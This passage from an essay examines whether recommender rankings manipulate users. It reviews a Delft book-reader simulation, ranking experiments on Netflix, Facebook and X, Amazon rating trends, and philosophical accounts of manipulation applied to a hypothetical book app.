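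Asking only beforehand also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues describe a man, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot serves only his initial preferences, it will encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. It seems best to ask both before and after. If a reader wanted the change in advance, accepted the method and is still glad of it afterwards, that is good evidence that the shift was welcome. When the earlier and later answers conflict, the pattern of approval isn't enough to decide between them, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable.

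Franklin and colleagues warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A reader who loves thrillers and vaguely wishes she preferred Proust may be better off with thrillers. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could aim to change users' meta-preferences, after which users would approve of whatever change to their ordinary preferences came next.

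### A simulation of book readers

In *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mondragón Briseño (2024) tried to measure how much deliberate prioritising changes preferences. The thesis uses an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated people each follow simple rules. It treats manipulation as hidden influence, so it compares readers who know about the prioritising with readers who do not.

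The main experiments use 150 simulated readers and 3,387 books, based on public data from Goodreads, a site where people catalogue and review books. The readers are split equally into casual, selective and avid groups, with daily chances of asking for a new book of 0.69%, 3.47% and 9.72%. Over the 500 simulated days, that comes to about 3, 17 and 49 books per reader.

Every reader starts with a tally of genres from his or her Goodreads history, and every book has the genre votes that Goodreads users gave it. The recommender lists the books whose genres best match the reader's tally. The reader then picks one according to the thesis's equation 2.1:

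P(xᵢ) = k · α⁻ⁱ

Here i is the book's position in the list, α is 2, and k is α − 1, or 1. The reader has a 50% chance of taking the top book, 25% for the second, 12.5% for the third, and so on. The reader's tally affects which books are on the list and in what order, but has no further effect on which one the reader takes.

A separate rule in the program updates the preferences by adding 1 to a simulated reader's tally, after each book, for every genre in which the book has any votes. One book in the data has 14,576 votes as a thriller and 1,253 as history, and a reader who finishes it gains one point in each genre.

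To measure the change, the thesis compares each reader's first tally, A, with the last, B, by their cosine similarity:

S = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

S is 1 when the proportions of the genres stay the same. The reported change is 1 − S, averaged over 20 runs and all 150 readers. If a reader with 10 points for history and none for thrillers gains 5 thriller points from five books, S falls to about 0.894, a change of 10.6%. For a reader who began with 40 points for history, the same five books would produce a change of only 0.8%. The percentages measure how much the mix of genres changed, not the share of readers or choices that changed.

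| Condition | What comes first in the list | Who knows of the boost | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Books closest to the reader's tally | There is no boost | 2.58% |
| Covert | Thrillers | Nobody | 9.79% |
| Overt | Thrillers, but only for readers who don't know | Half the readers | 4.01% |
| Overt with social influence | Books read by similar readers, then the same as in the overt condition | Half the readers | 3.64% |

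### How much the model assumes

Readers in the covert condition had little chance to read anything but thrillers. The code gives every thriller the maximum score, whatever the reader's tally, and the list has 50 places. If the catalogue contains at least 50 thrillers, nothing else appears. The reader chooses one based on its position in the list, and the tally rises. Mondragón Briseño admits that preferences were almost certain to change if the ranking did, and says the aim was to find out by how much.

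The size of the change depends heavily on the settings. In a sensitivity analysis, Mondragón Briseño tested 108 combinations: 27 kinds of boost, with either half or none of the readers aware of it, and with social influence on or off. Boosting thrillers, romance or paranormal books produced some of the largest changes. Boosting a random share of all books had no consistent effect, although small shares tended to change tallies more than large ones. Mondragón Briseño then chose thrillers for the main experiments partly because their effect was considerable, so 9.79% shouldn't be treated as typical of all boosts. The analysis did not vary the choice rule or the rule that adds 1 to the tally. All four conditions also used the same sample of 150 people, so repeating the runs 20 times can't show how other readers would differ.

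The simulation also assumes that knowing about the boost benefits readers, because the program removes the boost from the list of any simulated reader who knows about it. Mondragón Briseño compares this to scrolling past advertisements, but acknowledges that real people may choose a promoted item anyway, as buyers might in variant (b) of the book app.

The drop is oddly large, even within the model. If half the readers behaved as in the benchmark and half as in the covert condition, the average change would be about 6.2%. For the average to be 4.01%, the readers who didn't know would have to average about 5.4%, far below the covert condition's 9.79%. The thesis notes that the drop isn't proportional but doesn't explain why. Perhaps the readers whom the program left unaware happened to have tallies that thrillers changed less.

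Social influence reduces the change for a similarly mechanical reason. Each reader follows the five readers with the most similar tallies, and the program puts the books those five have read above the boosted ones. If the top ten books are unread, the choice rule gives the reader only about one chance in a thousand of picking anything below them. The difference between 4.01% and 3.64% is small, and the median reader changed by about 3% in both conditions. In the sensitivity analysis, knowledge of the boost seemed to increase the change when social influence was switched on. These results make it hard to rely on either social influence or knowledge of the boost as a protection.

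More basically, the model treats what someone reads as what they want. Reading a thriller adds the same point to a reader's tally whether they loved it or hated it, and the tally never goes down, so no reader can give up on a genre. Even in the benchmark, with no boost, the tallies changed by 2.58% because people kept reading. The boost also stays in place until the last day, so the model can't show whether anything would persist without it. If someone switched it off, the recommender would still match books to a tally full of thrillers. The simulated readers also have no meta-preferences, so there is no way to tell whether they would endorse the change.

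*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates users who have innate preferences and sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect them. This at least allows a user's choices to differ from what they want, though the modeller still has to decide how strongly users resist.

The Delft model shows how small effects can build up. If people choose mostly by position, and the recommender treats each choice as a sign of taste, boosting an item can steadily distort the recommender's estimate of what its readers like. We would need experiments on real users to find out whether the readers' own preferences change to match that estimate.

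Mondragón Briseño suggests that regulators could use the gap between the covert condition and the benchmark, an increase of 279.5%, as a parameter for judging real recommenders. They would compare test accounts that always take the top recommendation with test accounts that pick items close to their profile. Regulators could learn a good deal this way about how a platform ranks books, but an account that always takes the top recommendation has no preferences for the platform to change.

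## What experiments on live platforms show about ranking and its effects

The Delft simulation assumed that reading a book changes a reader's tastes, so it can't show whether ranking changes real people's tastes. Experiments on live platforms can come closer to showing this, but most measure what people watch, click or buy. Some measure political attitudes, and hardly any directly measure what people want.

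### What a recommendation adds on Netflix

The evidence is strongest for effects on what people choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) lists studies going back to 2004, including a laboratory experiment with hypothetical choices and tests on Google News, YouTube and Spotify. In all of them, people consumed more with personalised recommendations than without. The paper's own study, of Netflix, tries to separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste that prompted it. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor there.

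Separating the effect of a recommendation from a user's own taste is hard because Netflix recommends films to people who are likely to enjoy them. If those people watch a film more often than others do, the recommendation may be the cause, or they might have watched it anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues built a model that estimates how much each user likes each title from what the user has already watched, then adds a bonus if the title appears in a prominent place on the homepage. They fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025. To separate the bonus from taste, they used the random variation that Netflix includes in its recommendations so that the system can learn.

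A separate experiment tested the model. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from a chosen category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of other titles. The researchers measured how much of the viewing lost by the displaced titles moved to a given title, a share called the diversion ratio. If 100 fewer people watch the displaced titles and 30 more watch one film, that film's diversion ratio is 0.3. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ratios, so it seems to capture fairly well how viewers move between titles when the homepage changes.

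In the model, recommending a title to an average user triples their chance of watching it. Yet this effect, which Zielnicki and colleagues call exposure, makes up only 6.8% of the difference in the chance of watching between users who get the recommendation and an average user who doesn't. They attribute 51.3% to selection, which means the chosen users were already more likely to watch the title. The remaining 41.9% is targeting, which means a recommendation has a larger effect on the chosen users than on other people.

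For example, suppose 10 in every 10,000 average users would watch a film on a given day without a recommendation. Applying the study's average percentages to this one film gives the following numbers.

| Viewers per 10,000 users | Film not recommended | Film recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 10 | 30 |
| Users whom Netflix chooses | 161 | 304 |

The total difference is 304 − 10 = 294 viewers. Selection accounts for 161 − 10 = 151 of them, because 161 of the chosen users would have watched the film without a recommendation. Exposure accounts for another 20, the number of viewers a recommendation adds among average users. Among the chosen users, a recommendation adds 304 − 161 = 143 viewers, and the 123 beyond those 20 are the targeting effect.

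Recommendations therefore cause nearly half of the difference, because they cause both exposure and targeting. Exposure alone accounts for only 6.8%. A recommendation adds about seven times as many viewers when Netflix shows the film to the people it would have chosen as when it shows it to people at random. An owner who wants to sell more of its own books would do best to boost them for readers who were already close to buying them.

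The size of the targeting effect depends partly on the model's assumption that a title gets the same bonus for every user. In a model of this kind, that bonus adds more viewers among people who were already fairly likely to watch. If some people trust recommendations more than others do, the true split could be different.

Ignoring users' tastes also reduces viewing. In simulations, replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones reduced viewing by 16%, and recommending the most popular titles to everybody reduced it by 12%. Zielnicki and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because users would come to trust the recommendations less. An owner that promoted its own titles too heavily would presumably lose trust and viewing in the same way.

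Trust matters because a recommendation can affect what people believe as well as what they notice. Viewers may learn from it that a film exists, or come to think they would enjoy it. An earlier experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, tested these two effects separately. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, the information about quality played a meaningful part.

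The Netflix study can't show whether recommendations change what viewers want. In its model, a user's tastes vary with viewing history, so someone who has just watched a film about sport becomes more likely to watch a series about sport. The film may have created that interest or only revealed one the viewer already had. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences develop than in separating these explanations.

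### Facebook and Instagram without their usual ranking

Researchers studying politics often ask people about their attitudes, which viewing records can't show directly. Search engines were an early concern. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) cite 2015 work by Epstein and Robertson as evidence that the order of search results can influence political beliefs. They add that later studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that those systems trap people in "filter bubbles" of increasingly one-sided content.

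The largest experiments on social media took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. But their political knowledge, their positions on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

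Two related experiments had similar results. In one, with 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. Users saw far less political news, but neither polarization nor individual political attitudes changed (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

The other experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. These sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. Among 23,377 users, the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including views of the candidates and belief in false claims.

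These results count against the idea that any large change to a feed will soon change its reader's politics. They are weaker evidence that ranking has no effect. The participants had been using Facebook before the experiment, so the ranking may already have influenced them. The treatment also affected many nonpolitical posts, because political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. And the participants' friends still had their usual feeds, so any influence through conversation would have continued.

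Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), but they could have missed smaller effects.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off and switching it on might have different effects. In 2023 X let users choose between the chronological "Following" tab and the ranked "For You" tab, so the researchers could test both changes without X's help. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid each of them to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned tab always or most of the time.

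About a quarter of the participants, roughly 1,200 people, had been using the chronological tab beforehand. The researchers compared those in this group who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed on the chronological tab.

| Outcome for users who began on the chronological feed | Stayed | Switched to ranked feed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 |
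| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 |

(Some differences don't match the percentages exactly because of rounding.)

All four differences were statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the question about Trump runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

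Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The other 3,759 participants started on the ranked feed, and those who moved to the chronological feed gave much the same answers as those who stayed. On the three political questions, the differences were about one point or less, and none was significant. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one.

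Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out effects smaller than 0.12, which happens to be the average effect found on X. The two studies asked different questions on different platforms, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, Nyhan and colleagues could have missed a change in attitudes slightly smaller than the one on X, so the results conflict less than the labels "effect" and "no effect" suggest.

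### Followed accounts and persistence

The researchers attribute the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off to whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each tab. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. The share of posts by political activists was also higher in the ranked feed, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%, while the share by news organisations was lower, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%.

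People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, which also changed what they would see without the algorithm. At the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had not switched. Someone who follows an activist because of the algorithm will keep seeing the activist's posts after turning it off, which would explain why turning it off had so little effect.

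A separate experiment makes this explanation more plausible. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) tested the effect of giving young adults incentives to follow particular video creators during the 2024 US elections. Those who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. The incentives included quizzes, which may have made participants pay more attention than usual, but the result suggests that changing whom people follow can change their attitudes.

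The X experiment does not meet the test of lasting change suggested for the book app, because nobody switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. People who had switched to the ranked feed were still using it when they answered the final survey. The researchers observed that the effect on people's chronological feeds would outlast the algorithm, but they had to infer that the effect on attitudes would too.

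The researchers also couldn't rule out a difference between the two groups of users. The ranked feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They tended to be older and better educated, which the analysis took into account, but they may also have cared more about controlling what they saw, and so might react differently to the same posts. The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views changed little, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

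### Why the shift on X doesn't show intent

The experiment on X compared a whole ranking system with a chronological list. It did not isolate the effect of any multiplier or weight, and it included no information about why anyone had chosen one. It therefore does not show that Elon Musk, who owned X at the time, wanted the rightward shift, even though engineers had reportedly boosted his posts a few months earlier.

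A similar tilt existed before Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a long-running experiment in which nearly two million daily active accounts had a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

Optimising for engagement could produce this result without anyone favouring the right. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter's ranking amplified partisan posts and, more strongly, angry ones. If conservative accounts posted more provocative material, they would gain even if the system had no information about their politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found evidence for something like this on Twitter before it became X. The extra visibility of right-leaning accounts was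 more consistent with their posting more agitating content, or with attention from the platform's owner, than with a preference for their political stance.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, takes a similar view of the 2023 results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he argues that the algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts, which in that context happened to be more conservative. The change in attitudes could then be a by-product of competition for attention, which would make it learned steering, like variant (d) of the book app.

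However, an earlier bias doesn't prove that the later one was unintentional. A new owner might inherit a learned bias, discover it and keep it because he likes the result. The experiment would have produced the same numbers whether or not he kept it deliberately.

### Raising and lowering hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to the case against owners, because the researchers deliberately chose what to promote. They wrote a browser extension that re-ranked the "For You" feed on X as users opened it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

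The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. The extension left all feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved an average of 85 hostile posts per user per day far down some users' feeds and added about 11 per user per day to others'. Control groups kept their original feeds.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with roughly three years' change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that come close to zero, but the effects went in opposite directions, as one would expect if the hostile posts caused them.

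The change was also hard to notice. Participants had consented to the study and installed the extension, but about 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. An owner with full control of the ranking could presumably alter feeds unnoticed more easily than researchers using a browser extension.

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported feeling about five points less angry when they saw fewer hostile posts and about five points angrier when they saw more. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth remained, but participants answered that survey the day after the experiment ended.

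Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization on the same platform, but they tested a very different treatment. Switching tabs changed the whole mixture of news, entertainment and politics, so it could easily have had weaker or conflicting effects on hostility. The extension changed only users' exposure to the posts most likely to make them dislike their opponents, and cut it by about 91% in the group that saw fewer. Like the extension experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a larger test of new rankings with 9,386 users, found a statistically significant effect on polarization.

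Two degrees is a small shift. Someone who rated the other party's supporters at 30 would rate them at about 32 or 28. That may still be enough for an owner to sway a close election if the ranking reaches tens of millions of people, but the experiment did not measure votes.

### Does it become harder for readers to change their tastes?

An owner might also gain by keeping users' tastes as they are. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies profit from predicting what people will do, and that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. If she is right, Amazon would benefit from readers whose tastes stay the same. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) looked for evidence of this in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

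He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how much effort it takes for users to show a recommender that their preferences have changed. It starts with a score for each category of book in each period:

c = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ

Here r is the number of stars a reader gave a book, and m is how closely the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. A thriller that fits perfectly and gets four stars adds 4 to the reader's thriller score. The reader's usual range runs from two standard deviations below the recent average score to two above it. A reader's preferences count as changed when the score goes from above this range to below it. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between.

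Suppose Maya's thriller score rises above her usual range, is 5, 4 and 4 over the next three periods, and then drops below the range. Her barrier is 13, the sum of those three scores. If there had been only one period in between, with a score of 4, her barrier would have been 4. On this measure, a reader who takes longer to give up thrillers has had a harder time leaving them.

Rystrøm found that, after adjusting for how many books people rated, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years. He takes this as evidence that changing preferences became harder for the readers he analysed, but says he has not found a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

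The finding is hard to interpret because the data contain no record of what Amazon recommended. Readers may have taken longer to leave a category because Amazon kept showing them more of the same, or because publishers brought out longer series, or because the kind of person who rates books online had changed. The measure also covers only about 50,000 of the roughly 15 million users in the data, since it requires many ratings and a large enough drop in a category. The early years have very few observations, which makes the long-term trend less certain. Comparing Amazon with a non-commercial book site over the same period, or varying the recommendations at random, could better test whether Amazon's recommendations were the cause.

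### Ranking changes what there is to read

An experiment that changes some users' feeds can also miss an effect on all users, because ranking influences what people post. Clementson argues that this influence could do serious harm even if studies of short-term persuasion keep giving mixed results.

The Meta and X experiments could not have detected an effect of ranking on what people post, because the treatment and control groups saw different selections from the same supply of posts. If years of ranking had made that supply angrier, both groups would have seen angrier posts, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

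The book app could affect supply in the same way. Suppose a fifth of new books are thrillers and the app starts boosting them. Publishers notice and commission more, until thrillers are two fifths of what they publish. If the app then removes the boost, a reader who chooses new books at random will pick twice as many thrillers as he did before the boost, even though his tastes haven't changed. Readers who never used the app will also find more thrillers in the shops.

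Clementson's article is a commentary, and the evidence for its mechanism is mixed. The study of Twitter's engagement ranking found that the ranking amplified angry posts, which gives authors a reason to write them. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts got more than other kinds. On those figures, a writer seeking attention would learn to write about politics but would gain nothing extra from being hostile. A study comparing what the same authors wrote before and after a change in ranking would be better evidence than either.

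### Which of the four changes the evidence supports

A ranking can change what people notice, choose, believe or want, and the evidence differs a good deal between these.

| Evidence | Changes it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Noticing and choosing, and probably believing | Whether watching a title creates a taste or reveals one |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Noticing, since people saw different posts, and choosing how long to stay | Whether there were small or slow effects on attitudes |
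| X, ranked and chronological feeds | Choosing whom to follow, and believing | Whether new policy priorities reflect new wants |
| X, hostile posts re-ranked | A change in feeling towards the other party | Whether the change outlasts the treatment, and whether it comes from new beliefs |
| Amazon book ratings | None of the four clearly | Whether recommendations had any part in the trend |
| The argument about supply | Noticing and choosing | How much producers respond to ranking |

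The change in policy priorities on X comes closest to a change in what people want, because a priority is partly a view about what the government ought to do. But a change in beliefs could also explain it. Someone who sees more posts about crime may come to think that crime is rising and give it a higher priority, while caring about safety no more than before. Researchers could test this by giving some participants accurate crime figures at the end of the experiment. If their priorities returned to normal, the ranking had mainly changed their beliefs.

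## Whether deliberate prioritising fits accounts of manipulation

The third premise of the case against owners is that deliberate prioritising fits a defensible account of manipulation. The experiments show that ranking can change what people choose, and perhaps what they believe or want, but a newspaper's book critic can do this too, and nobody accuses her of manipulating her readers just because they buy what she praises. Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen published separate books on it within months of each other in 2025, and the *Journal of Practical Ethics* is devoting two issues to the debate between them, according to *Manipulation* (De Marco and Davies, 2026).

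### Persuasion, coercion and the space between

Most accounts distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late in summer. She can argue that customers shop later on long days, so the staff would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can consider her argument or offer and refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them by leaving no acceptable alternative. In all these cases the staff understand what she is doing and could later explain why they stayed.

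The book app doesn't coerce anyone when it moves book A to second place, because A is still on sale one line further down. It doesn't persuade in this sense either, because a multiplier gives readers nothing to weigh. Pleasant music in a shop is also neither persuasion nor coercion, but few people would call it manipulation, so an account of manipulation has to say what else is needed.

Whichever book comes first will influence readers, but the fact that some book has to come first doesn't justify every reason for putting one there. An owner might object that this influence is unavoidable, so choosing the first book on purpose can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. This doesn't entitle a man on his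 way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

None of the main accounts of manipulation requires that a person's preferences change. A boost that leads Maya, the reader of history books, to buy a single thriller could manipulate her choice without changing her preferences. A critic who claims that an owner manipulated her preferences has to show both that the influence was manipulative and that it changed them.

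### Influence that people don't see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand the decision. The weaknesses may be common biases, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

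In their longer article, Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only strictly necessary one of these conditions, and add that the manipulator must intend it. A hidden influence works by exploiting a weakness. Targeting the influence at a particular person makes it more effective and more worrying.

In variant (a), where the owner secretly boosts its own books for profit, readers can see that B comes first but can't see the multiplier or the reason for it. Is that enough to make the influence hidden? The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the originators of nudging, has objected that hiddenness is too hard to define. A government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets surely doesn't have to explain the psychology that makes them work.

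Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. Anyone can guess that health officials use such pictures to discourage smoking. But if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would have been hidden even though everyone had seen the pictures. A reader who assumes that "Recommended for you" reflects her own tastes is in a similar position if B is first because of its profit margin. On this account, variant (a) is manipulation.

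It is less obvious that the boost exploits a weakness. Susser and colleagues consider it "plausibly manipulative" for a cafeteria to place healthy food at eye level, because this works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. The first slot in a list works in much the same way. But starting at the top of a well-sorted list is sensible, so the boost takes advantage of a good habit. This makes variant (a) a fairly mild case. It would be much worse if the app raised books about loneliness late at night for readers whose behaviour suggested they were lonely. Facebook faced a similar suspicion in 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on an internal document about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. The company denied using such information to target advertisements.

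Good intentions do not stop the owner's ranking from being manipulation. Susser and colleagues describe friends who know you would like to drink less and post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles without knowing about the plan, and you stay sober. Your friends have manipulated you, even though the result is better by your own standards. Variant (c), the quiet boost for readers' good, is manipulation for the same reason.

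The label in variant (b) removes the covertness, provided readers can see and understand it. A sentence on page 30 of the app's terms of service would not remove it. Variant (d), where the algorithm learned to favour B, isn't manipulation on this account because nobody intended to hide anything.

An owner might say that it never hid the boost in variant (a) and just didn't mention it. One test is whether the owner would mind if readers found out. If it kept quiet because it expected disclosure to reduce sales, it intended the influence to stay hidden, but the case that it meant to hide the influence is weaker if it had never considered the matter.

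### Manipulation in plain sight

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation needn't be hidden. One of his examples, taken from Anne Barnhill, is a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but Janice feels guilty and cancels.

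Another example more closely resembles a recommender system. Zaire, who works in online marketing, is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She hadn't planned to have children, knows exactly why the advertisements are there and tries to ignore them. Even so, she begins to doubt her decision. If this is manipulation, a person can be manipulated even when she fully understands how a system selects what she sees.

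Klenk also points out that, oddly, the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think if they saw him in a more expensive model. If the buyer notices the trick, the account implies that he wasn't manipulated. But whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what he did, not on how alert the buyer was. The account also seems to make victims partly responsible for failing to notice, and it may encourage governments to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators.

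Susser and colleagues deny that open temptation is manipulation. They argue that if your friends, knowing you shouldn't drink, parade martinis in front of you, either you can't resist and they have coerced you, or you can resist and have given in to a bad reason. In both cases you knew what was happening. This is plausible for martinis, but it doesn't describe Zaire well. Nobody has forced her, and she hasn't obviously accepted a bad reason, because she may not know where her doubts come from. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) suggest a better reply, that someone may know in general that Facebook influences her but lose sight of this while absorbed in using it. Zaire might understand the system and still fail to notice what each advertisement does to her.

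A simpler reply to the salesman case is that a salesman whose trick fails has still tried to manipulate, since Susser and colleagues call attempted covertness central to manipulation. Klenk answers that they can't rely on this, because they also insist that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware. He adds that if attempts are enough, evidence that online influence has become more hidden gives less support to their account.

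The first answer isn't convincing, because an account of manipulation can distinguish attempts from successes. In their longer article, Susser and colleagues separate manipulation, which has to affect the target's decision, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. Suppose Maya reads about the app's boost in Tuesday's newspaper. The boost may have manipulated her on Monday but not on Wednesday. But the owner is doing the same thing on both days and still relies on most readers not knowing about it, so its practice is manipulative throughout.

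Appealing to attempted hiding doesn't explain Janice's case, because Mike hides nothing and doesn't need to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nagging and peer pressure raise the same difficulty. The encyclopedia also describes a more modest view, on which only the intention behind an influence has to be hidden. This view fits variant (a) well, since readers see where B is but not why, but it doesn't fit Mike, whose intention is obvious. The hidden-influence account probably describes one important kind of manipulation, which includes secret boosts, but misses others.

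### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk replaces hiddenness with a lack of concern for reasons. On his account, a person aims to manipulate someone if and only if:

1. the person aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method; and
2. the person disregards whether that method reveals to the other any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

He called this careless influence. The second condition is about the method, so an influencer who cares a great deal about the other person's interests can still meet it. Parents who trick a small child into going to bed may have excellent reasons for wanting the child to sleep, but they didn't choose the trick because it would reveal those reasons.

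To apply the definition, Klenk proposes asking what the influencer would have done if the method had revealed no reasons. He takes the example of Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. If its designers would have sent them anyway, in order to increase use of the app, the reminders are manipulative. (His manuscript gives the opposite answer at this point, but his definition requires this one.)

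In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) later changed the name to indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. He also replaced the influencer's aim with the function of the influence, so the account can cover systems whose effects nobody specifically intended. On this version, YouTube's "watch next" feature is manipulative because its function is to keep people watching, and it selects an extremist video regardless of whether the viewer has a reason to watch it.

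All four variants of the book app meet the later definition. In (a), the owner chose the multiplier of 1.5 for profit and would have kept it even if readers could learn nothing about B from its position. The label in (b) gives readers a reason for caution, but no reason to buy the book. In (c), the owner thinks readers have good reason to read B, but they can't learn that reason from the multiplier. A note explaining why the book is worth their time would have been persuasion.

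Variant (d) shows the difference between the two versions. The owner told the algorithm to maximise spending and didn't care how, so it was careless about getting readers to spend. But it never aimed to get anyone to read B, so the earlier definition doesn't cover its influence on that choice. The later definition does, because the algorithm put B first to raise spending, not to show readers why they might want B.

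### Falling short of ideals

Noggle's account, first published in 1996, holds that beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Jongepier and Klenk quote his definition of manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short of these ideals". The relevant ideals are the ones the manipulator accepts for the other person. When Iago convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, he manipulates Othello because he knows that she is faithful. A friend who sincerely believed the rumour and passed it on would be mistaken but not manipulating anyone.

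Whether variant (a) is manipulation therefore depends on what the owner thinks of B. If the owner believes that A would suit Maya better and wants her to think otherwise, it manipulates her. If it believes the books are equally good for her and chooses between them by profit, it may not be manipulating her. If it only wants more people to notice B, it hasn't clearly tried to make any belief, desire or emotion worse. In variant (c), the owner tries to bring readers' desires closer to what it thinks they have reason to want, which is the opposite of manipulation on this view.

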